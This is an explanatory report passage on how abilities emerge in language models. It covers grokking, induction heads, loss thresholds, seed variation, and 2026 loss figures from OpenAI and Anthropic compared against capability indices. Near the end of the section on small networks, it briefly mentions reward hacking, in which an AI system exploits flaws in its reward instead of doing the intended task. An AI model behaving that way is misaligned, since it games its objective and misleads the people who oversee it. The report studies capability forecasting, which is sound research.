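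We can use these two numbers to test whether the simple formula applies to agents. If every checkpoint were an independent event with a 54.8 percent chance of success, the agent would complete a 27-checkpoint task about once in 11 million attempts. It actually completed one task in five, so its successes must have been concentrated in certain tasks, with many checkpoints passing or failing together.

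Partial credit was also misleading in the other direction. On the longest tasks, complete successes fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high, so partial scores alone would have made the agent look much closer to finishing than it was. Checkpoints can reveal progress that a pass-or-fail score misses, but no formula yet converts them into a probability of complete success, so evaluators of long tasks also have to measure that probability directly.

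## How abilities can change suddenly inside the model

A better scoring rule removes many jumps, but not all of them. Researchers can examine the parameters of small neural networks, and they have sometimes found that a network switched to a new way of solving a task. The best-understood examples are changes within one network as it trains, whereas the jumps of 2022 were differences between finished models of different sizes. An ability can appear suddenly during training but improve gradually with model size, or the reverse.

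### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, to do arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. In division modulo 97, for example, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 96. The network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters. The researchers trained it on half of all possible problems and tested it on the other half.

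Within 1,000 training steps, the model got nearly all the training problems right, but it had only memorized them. Its accuracy on unseen problems stayed close to chance for about 100,000 steps, then rose to nearly perfect by about a million. The researchers called this late improvement grokking.

The rise looks abrupt on a logarithmic time axis, although it took up to 900,000 of the million steps. The delay also depended on the amount of training data. On another task, when the training set held 25 to 30 percent of the problems, using 1 percent less data lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50 percent. With much larger training sets, scores on seen and unseen problems rose roughly together.

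To find out what happens during the wait, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer network that had learned addition modulo 113. It turns each number into a set of angles and adds two numbers by adding their angles. To answer a + b, it gives every candidate answer c a score that is roughly a weighted sum of five terms:

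cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

All five waves equal 1 when c is correct, so they add up at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. For 100 + 50 modulo 113, the correct answer is 37. With equal weights, 37 would score 5 and 38 would score about −2.

Once they knew the finished method, the researchers went back to earlier versions of the network and measured how much of it was already there. They removed everything from the network's output except the five frequencies and calculated the loss that remained. They also removed only the five frequencies, which showed how well the network could still do by memory. Training had three phases (an epoch is one pass through the training problems):

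| Epochs | Inside the network | Loss on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorizes the training problems | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It gradually builds the method based on angles | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It sheds the memorized answers | Falls suddenly |

The network therefore built the right method gradually, over 8,000 epochs in which its test results hardly moved. The researchers attribute both the building of this method and the shedding of the memorized answers to weight decay, a rule that keeps pushing parameters toward zero during training. Weight decay favors the angle method because it works with smaller parameters than memorization does. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network did not grok.

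These measurements would have given poor warning, because the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this is typical of such measures. Nanda and colleagues add that even with the measures, they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. A developer might still use a measure from one model to monitor the next, if both solve the task the same way.

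Grokking also depends heavily on how researchers set up the training. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which involves no neural network. Success after a long delay is therefore not unique to large models, and a network can learn the same task without the delay.

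### Induction heads

In language models, the mechanism itself can form abruptly. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied snapshots of 34 transformers saved during training. They focused on attention heads, the components that let a transformer use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, models with induction heads got better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

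The researchers measured how much a model learns from the text in front of it by comparing its loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. The later token should be easier to predict because the model has more text to go on. The difference was less than 0.15 nats until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, which covers perhaps 1 to 2 percent of a large model's training. The change was big enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve, while the effect of learning arithmetic would be far too small to see.

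The evidence that the heads caused the improvement is strong for small models. When the researchers disabled induction heads in small models built only from attention layers, almost all of this learning from context disappeared. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form induction heads, because two heads in different layers have to work together, and its learning from context never improved much. It improved much more when the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough. For large models, the evidence is only correlational, and the researchers had just 15 snapshots of each model.

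The ability appeared suddenly during training, but the gain was about 0.4 nats at every size with at least two layers. Comparing these models only after training would not have revealed the abrupt change. Developers who want to catch new abilities early therefore have a reason to test during training as well as at the end.

The timing of sudden changes can also be predictable. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the length of the text the model reads, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) confirms, in a less simplified setting, that loss drops suddenly when the induction-head circuit forms.

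Other skills develop more gradually, even in the same network. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) follows a transformer as it learns to solve algebra problems from examples in its prompt. The abilities to copy facts and to recognize which answers are possible appeared suddenly, but the ability to rule out inconsistent answers improved steadily, apparently because it built on copying.

### A threshold in the training loss

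Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for sudden changes in the ordinary pretraining of much larger models. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a saved copy of each on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss and found that models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

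On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. These were two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the word problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese. Du and colleagues describe the pattern with a simple formula:

score above chance = 0 if L ≥ η, and f(L) if L < η

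L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, and f(L) rises as the loss falls. Because loss depends on model size, models trained on the same amount of text will perform at chance until they are big enough to bring the loss below η.

Du and colleagues then checked whether the scoring rule was responsible. On both exams, the probability that the model gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, another continuous measure, improved earlier, but they argue that this wasn't progress on the task. Lower Brier scores are better, and on questions with four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the right answer. No model scored better than 0.75 until its loss had passed the threshold.

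The same point weakens some of the evidence for smooth progress. According to Du and colleagues, on the four tasks that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored with the Brier score, only the largest model did better than assigning equal probability to every answer. They also object to tracking only the probability of the correct answer's text, because a model that learns what answers generally look like will give more probability to both right and wrong answers.

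The evidence is weaker for word problems. Du and colleagues scored these only by exact match, and later studies that gave models hints or many attempts found measurable progress on GSM8K in models that would normally score near zero. On the exams, a model has to work out the answer and also give it as a letter, so the threshold may be where models learn the format. However, scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the start, which counts against this explanation. Du and colleagues suspect that the exams are harder.

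Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually. The ability is emergent in the sense that extending the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the climb. The threshold value of 2.2 applies only to models trained on this text and with this tokenization. Du and colleagues could not confirm the threshold in two other model families, because the largest Pythia model was still at chance on MMLU and GSM8K and no intermediate versions of LLaMA were available.

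### How many sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve

If abilities appear suddenly, the smoothness of the overall loss curve needs an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, and that a model either has each one or doesn't. Models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and the frequencies follow a power law. The share of tokens that depend on skill number k is

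p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1. Suppose that the loss on a token is b before the model has the necessary skill and a afterwards. A model with the n most useful skills then has an average loss of

L_n ≈ a + (b − a)/(α·ζ(α+1)) × n^(−α)

This has the form of the scaling law, with a as the floor. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, so the loss falls smoothly as the model grows.

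For example, if α = 1, b = 5 nats and a = 1 nat, about one token in 4,100 depends on skill 50.

| Skills learned | Average loss | Loss on tokens that need skill 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.231 | 5 |
| 49 | 1.049 | 5 |
| 50 | 1.048 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.024 | 1 |

When the model acquires skill 50, the probability it gives to the correct token where that skill is needed jumps from 0.7 percent to 37 percent, but the average loss falls by only 0.001 nats. Real loss curves are much flatter than the one in this example. For Pythia, Michaud and colleagues measured the scaling exponent α at 0.083, so ten times as many skills would remove only about 17 percent of the excess loss.

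They first tested the theory on an artificial task made of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, a network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular binary digits was odd or even. The networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency starting with the most common, while the average loss followed a power law.

The evidence from real text is less clear. When the researchers compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens, they found some tokens on which the loss dropped at one particular size. On most tokens, the loss improved at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on several skills, but this explanation is hard to disprove because enough small steps can imitate any smooth curve. They concede that a gradual process might explain the data more simply. They also had only one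 model of each size, so they could not rule out that some of the sharp drops were due to chance.

In a further check, they grouped 10,000 tokens by the parameters that a model seemed to use in predicting them. If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the theory but also with many other theories. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory can accurately predict how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training.

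If the theory is roughly right, a forecaster could estimate when a model will learn a skill by measuring how often that skill helps predict the training text. Skills that are useful in very few documents would come late, and these may well include some specialized dangerous knowledge.

### Tasks that need several skills at once

A task can also improve suddenly because it combines skills that each improve slowly. Michaud and colleagues mention a framework by Arora and Goyal in which predicting a piece of text requires several skills together. A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose that a task requires m skills chosen at random, and that the model has a share s of all skills. The chance that it has every skill it needs is about

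s^m

If each task requires m = 5 skills, a model that has half of all skills can do 3 percent of the tasks. With 70 percent of skills it can do 17 percent, and with 90 percent it can do 59 percent. The formula resembles the one for exact-match scores, but here it describes what the model can do. If a model that lacks one required skill can't start on the answer, partial credit will not make the rise smoother.

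By the same formula, a model with 90 percent of skills needs to reach only about 95 percent to be as good at ten-skill tasks as it was at five-skill tasks. Halving the share of missing skills doubles the number of skills the model can combine. Even 1,000 skills make more than 8 trillion different sets of five, so evaluators can't test them all.

Testing the skills separately can give warning, just as measuring accuracy per step can for a long cyberattack. This depends on the evaluator having the right list of skills and on the model being able to combine them once it has them.

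### Identical training, different abilities

Most studies that compare model sizes use only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained 200 small transformers of each size to add long numbers. Transformers of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the training data. The training numbers had up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested the transformers on 40-digit numbers.

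At many sizes the results fell into two groups. Some transformers had learned to add numbers longer than any they had practiced on, and others mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the accuracy of those runs. The most common result, however, switched abruptly from failure to success. An invented example shows why. Suppose that a successful run scores 90 percent and a failed run scores zero:

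| Relative model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most likely score of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 8 | 80% | 72% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump between the second and third rows. The average over many runs rises steadily, although no individual model scores 36 or 54 percent.

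The scoring rule doesn't explain the two groups, because they remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, which changes continuously as a model improves. Size did have one abrupt effect. Highly successful runs suddenly appeared once the transformers had three layers, which the researchers interpret as the minimum needed for the task, but most runs did not succeed until the transformers were larger.

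Training a large language model 200 times would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues ran a more realistic test by partly resetting existing models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 percent MMLU data, nearly all the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10 percent, they split into one group near zero and another at 25 percent or above, and the split also appeared in their loss on the questions. Above 20 percent, all the smaller models scored around chance or better, as the larger ones already did at 10 percent.

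This experiment is less striking than it sounds, because chance level on MMLU is 25 percent. The two groups differed mainly in whether a model had relearned to reply with a valid letter, and less in knowledge of the subjects. Resetting two layers is also a much smaller disturbance than training from scratch. Still, the experiment shows that luck in training can determine whether a fairly modern model has a simple ability. The average loss doesn't reveal which models have it, since the training losses of the 80 models formed a single smooth cluster.

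*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one initial parameter by about one part in ten billion can affect the trained model as much as choosing new values for all of them. The resulting models usually perform about equally well on average, but their differences matter for abilities that appear in only some training runs.

### What this means for testing one large model

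A developer usually trains only one copy of its largest model. Tests on that copy are valid evidence about it, but weaker evidence about the training method. If the developer trains another model the same way, the new model could have an ability that the first one lacked, so it needs its own tests. Asking the first model more questions would measure that model more precisely, but wouldn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

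Small models are also less informative than they seem. Suppose a developer trains one model at each of five sizes, and each has a 20 percent chance of acquiring some ability. There is a 33 percent chance that none of the five will acquire it. If a sixth, larger model then has the ability, the developer may conclude that the ability requires a model that large, even though any of the smaller ones could have acquired it. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend separately forecasting the chance that a run acquires the ability and how well a successful run will perform. Small models are cheap enough to train several times, so a developer could estimate both at small scale and extrapolate.

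### From small networks to large ones

Grokking in arithmetic may not tell us much about large language models. The small networks were trained on the same few thousand problems thousands of times, while large models are trained on most of their text only once. In the English and Chinese text that Du and colleagues used, for example, more than 93 percent of documents never repeated. Nanda and colleagues also point out that their network solved one task with one circuit, and that analyzing it took a lot of manual work. Larger models use many circuits for harder tasks.

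Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained with roughly one pass through its text. They report "local" grokking, in which the loss on one group of training texts levels off and performance on related test questions jumps later. The delay was longer for more difficult material. They did not find a single moment at which the model began to generalize.

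The method probably exaggerates the jumps. Li and colleagues focused on questions that the model eventually answered correctly and consistently, and grouped them by when it began to do so. Accuracy on such a group will almost inevitably rise sharply at that point, even if the model's overall progress is smooth. They also examined only ten versions of the model from across pretraining, so a change that looks sudden could have taken a tenth of the run.

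Their evidence about the inside of the model is more convincing. OLMoE contains components called "experts", only a few of which process any given token. After the loss on a text had leveled off, the model kept changing which experts it used for that text, and it increasingly used similar sequences of experts for different texts. These changes correlated with later benchmark results. A model may therefore still be changing in ways that affect its abilities after its loss curve has flattened. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports reorganizations that don't appear in the usual loss curve but can be seen in the words that small models produce.

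Krakauer and colleagues would require internal evidence of this kind before calling an ability emergent. In their view, the network must both succeed at the task and have formed a new, more compact internal representation of it. The modular-addition network seems to meet that standard, since it replaced thousands of memorized answers with a few rotations. The same is much harder to show for an ability of a large model. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described grokking as the setting where internal measures of progress had been demonstrated most completely.

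Random variation seems more likely to carry over to larger models, at least for abilities near the limit of what a model can learn. In the MMLU experiment, the larger Qwen model reliably relearned what the smaller one relearned only sometimes. An even larger model would presumably learn more tasks reliably, but it would still learn some harder ones only in some runs. These would include dangerous capabilities that the model is only just able to learn.

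None of these experiments measured a dangerous capability. The closest case is reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing the intended task. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which as little as 30 percent more parameters was enough to cause it. A developer who tests one model for every tenfold increase in size could easily miss where such a change begins.

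## What training loss shows about capabilities, and what it misses

In the experiments by Du and colleagues, models with the same pretraining loss got about the same benchmark scores before any post-training. If the same were true of the strongest commercial models, a developer could use a new model's loss to estimate how capable, and perhaps how dangerous, it was likely to be. Outsiders could not check this until late 2026 because the leading companies rarely shared their loss figures. OpenAI published its figures on November 22, and Anthropic published its own on December 4.

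### OpenAI's loss figures

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model is one that has finished pretraining but not started post-training. OpenAI tested every model on the same text, which came from its own codebase and was kept out of training. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, calls the measure log-perplexity, another name for loss. The losses in the table come from the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

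| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% |

A model's loss also determines how much it can compress a text. A token that the model gives probability p compresses to −log₂(p) bits, so a million tokens of OpenAI's code would compress to about 1.42 million bits with GPT-3.5 and 1.06 million with the unreleased model. Pachocki sees this kind of compression as the main source of a model's intelligence, and most other techniques as ways to harness it. The idea is plausible for code, because predicting the next line of an unfamiliar program often requires working out what the program does.

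Pachocki also prefers loss for practical reasons, according to 机器之心's summary. Loss is a single number that covers a broad range of abilities, and it doesn't stop being informative the way a benchmark does when models approach a perfect score. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it might also give them warning of abilities that nobody has tested. That warning would be especially valuable because forecasts from small models need an existing benchmark.

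### Which abilities appeared at which loss

Pachocki links several advances to points on the curve. According to 自由時報, OpenAI noticed important new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once loss fell below 0.8. At about 0.76, models began to make breakthroughs on open mathematical problems. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Pachocki expects further major advances at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that existing tests may not cover them.

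Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He seems right about the past. Pachocki published the milestones after the models had reached them, and anyone could have attached the same labels to another quantity that changed over the same years. The models near 0.76 had also gone through much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4, so their mathematical results can't be credited to loss alone.

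The prediction for 0.68 to 0.70 is hard to test because it doesn't name an ability, so almost any impressive result near that level would seem to confirm it. A more useful prediction would name a task, such as breaking into a specified test network, and give the loss at which a model should succeed half the time.

Even so, a developer can use the milestones without knowing what comes next. Between 0.8 and 0.76, OpenAI's models went from notable mathematical ability to results on open problems. The gap between the unreleased model and the middle of Pachocki's range is about the same size. That is a good reason to test the next models widely, but it doesn't show which tests to build.

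### How much faster loss fell in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, examined how quickly OpenAI's loss had fallen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet at a break point:

loss = A − 0.022·(t − T) before the break

loss = A − 0.156·(t − T) after it

Here t is the date in years, T is the break in February 2026, and A is the fitted loss at T. The slope is 7.1 times as steep after the break as before it. The fit excludes the unreleased model, whose loss is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra. That gap equals about two months of progress at the new rate, or 16 months at the old one.

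The size of the speedup depends on how one fits the trend. METR estimates roughly four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The earlier figures don't follow a straight line. Loss fell by 0.073 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by only 0.011 from GPT-4 in 2023 to o3 in 2025, so including GPT-3.5 makes the earlier trend steeper and the speedup smaller. Another difficulty is that the later trend covers only about nine months.

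GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, complicates the trend further. Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of 0.066 a year, which is three times the old rate rather than seven times. The choice of rate makes a large difference to forecasts. The table shows how long OpenAI would need to get from 0.732 to Pachocki's range at each rate, starting in November 2026.

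| Annual fall in loss | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022, the rate before 2026 | 17 months | 28 months |
| 0.066, the average since GPT-4.5 | 6 months | 9 months |
| 0.156, the rate since February 2026 | 2.5 months | 4 months |

The chart also has dates on its horizontal axis, whereas a scaling law relates loss to computation. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same plot against training FLOPs. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Researchers combine the two in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms.

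We can't convert OpenAI's losses to effective compute either without knowing the floor of the scaling law, which OpenAI hasn't published. Suppose the exponent is 0.084, as on the OpenEuroLLM curve. If the floor for OpenAI's code is zero, lowering the loss from 0.876 to 0.761 takes about 5 times as much effective compute. If the floor is 0.5, it takes about 77 times as much. The real exponent may well be different, but the example shows how much the estimate depends on the floor.

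Training loss reflects both better algorithms and larger runs, so it can reveal progress that a count of FLOPs would miss. The gains from better algorithms can be large. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs in training, far below outside estimates.

### Why loss may have fallen faster

gw thinks that OpenAI was mostly catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of computing power kept growing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is close to the break in METR's chart. OpenAI could then have used its spare computing power for a few progressively larger runs.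 By gw's estimate, there were five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the largest runs usually take three or four, so the timing works if some of them overlapped.

Catching up would be less alarming than a permanent change of pace, because the accumulated improvements and spare computing power would eventually run out. This explanation fits the nearly flat losses from GPT-4 to o3. But it relies on outside guesses about training schedules, and gw offers it only as a default explanation to rule out.

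Another possibility is that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research. According to 自由時報, Pachocki says that automation played only a small part in the gains of 2026 and mainly credits long-term research and computing power. But Pachocki expects that AI could contribute to a series of breakthroughs in pretraining as early as 2027. If it does, the faster decline could continue after the delayed work is used up.

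The break might also come partly from the measurement, a concern the philosopher Toby Ord has raised about the shape of OpenAI's curve. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a little test text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this.

Changing the tokenizer can change the average loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. Suppose a program is 1,000 tokens long and the average loss is 0.90 nats per token, for a total of 900 nats. If a new tokenizer splits the same program into 900 tokens and the total stays the same, the average rises to 1.00. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead avoids this problem. The known tokenizer change happened in 2024, so it could have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o,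 but it doesn't explain a sudden fall two years later.

The choice of test text is a more serious limitation. OpenAI published losses only for code, and a developer can lower these by training on more or better code. Raschka mentions that pretraining teams adjust the share of code in the training data. A base model could improve faster on OpenAI's test code than on chemistry or history, and the published curve wouldn't show the difference.

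Anthropic's figures provide a partial check, since they come from a different company and different text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's loss curve in response to Pachocki. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. 机器之心 gives these values:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
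| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 |
| Best internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic measures loss in its own units and on its own text, so Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 doesn't mean it is better than a model with a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's scale. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

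Anthropic's speedup looks largest if you include its unreleased models. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the best internal model, it fell at a rate of 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the speedup, because internal models are usually ahead of released ones.

METR suggests that OpenAI's break may look sharper partly because its loss had been relatively flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up. The Anthropic data also make it less likely that a quirk of OpenAI's test set explains the whole effect, although they support a speedup much smaller than sevenfold.

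### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers measure these losses before reinforcement learning. In that later stage, a model attempts tasks such as math problems, and training makes the kinds of answers that succeed more likely. Two products can therefore have very different abilities even if their base models have nearly the same loss.

To compare finished models across many benchmarks, researchers use a capability index, a single score fitted to all of them. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the kind of formula involved, using a similar index for mathematics:

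chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit above that has a 73 percent chance. The researchers find the values that best fit all the results, then rescale the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

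Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which Faisal reports:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before they answer, so part of the gain comes from more computation per answer.

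Like GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and it scored 10 points higher, so better pretraining did help. But o3 gained more than twice as much over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. Ranking the models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, although GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower.

Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but according to 机器之心 they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. That 10.5-point gain is slightly larger than the 9.5-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, which had losses of 0.250 and 0.237. A lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher score either. An internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored 1.6 points lower.

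Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A base model with a very low loss may still perform below that lower limit on a test if nobody has trained it to follow instructions or use tools. Its loss is therefore better evidence of what a competent developer could get it to do than of what it will do when first tested.

None of this contradicts the results of Du and colleagues, because they compared base models trained on the same text. But their thresholds can't be applied to finished products, because the same loss can correspond to a model that fails at a task and to one that has since learned it through reinforcement learning.

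### Why capability indices show no matching break

OpenAI's loss may have begun to fall several times faster in early 2026, but METR found no matching speedup in the ECI or in its own capability index. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141, which at the same rate would add about 50 points to o3's score of 149. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, a gain of 27. One pair of models is a weak basis for a conversion rate, but the index clearly rose less than this calculation suggests.

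Progress on the index had sped up earlier, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index became faster around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Its best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. It chose between eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier models and checking how well it predicted later ones. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

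This acceleration may have reached different companies at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), finds that the ECI scores of OpenAI's best models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that the scores of Anthropic's best models did the same in late 2025. Some observers have credited the later change to coding agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suggests instead that both companies got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, but Anthropic got it later. The Anthropic data are sparse and noisy, but the suggestion would explain why the industry's overall trend has not sped up twice.

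On December 5, 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed a possible explanation for the mismatch between loss and the indices. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens, for example to plan, check their work and correct mistakes. The indices let models write a lot before they answer, so better use of these tokens can raise the scores even if the base model hardly changes. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the balance between these two sources of progress has varied among OpenAI's models.

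This could hide a break. Suppose the index rises by 15 points every year. In one year, better base models contribute 2 points and better use of output tokens contributes 13. The next year, base models contribute 10 points and better use of tokens only 5. Progress in pretraining has become five times faster, but the index still rises at the same rate.

This explanation is tentative and comes from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports, but some evidence fits it. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that its models can do more tasks without written reasoning as loss falls. Scores on tests that severely limit output should therefore follow loss more closely than the indices do. If METR's explanation is right and OpenAI gave all 13 models the same tasks, allowing only short answers, the results should show a clear speedup in 2026.

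WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, comes close to such a test. In April 2026, Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, although progress on the other three measures had sped up with reasoning models. One would expect this if WeirdML scores depend more on the base model. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, and the analysis came too early to show whether progress has sped up since.

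The indices may also miss some progress. They depend on the benchmarks their makers include, and Epoch AI points out that the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, so an improvement in other kinds of work might hardly affect them. Index points also depend partly on the formula. Nobody knows whether ten points represent the same improvement at 130 as at 170, so a steady line on an index doesn't prove that capability is improving steadily.

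If METR's explanation is correct, the base models of 2026 improved a great deal, while the methods for using many output tokens contributed less than before. That would be a reason for caution, because better post-training could then raise capabilities quickly without any further fall in loss.

### What loss can warn of

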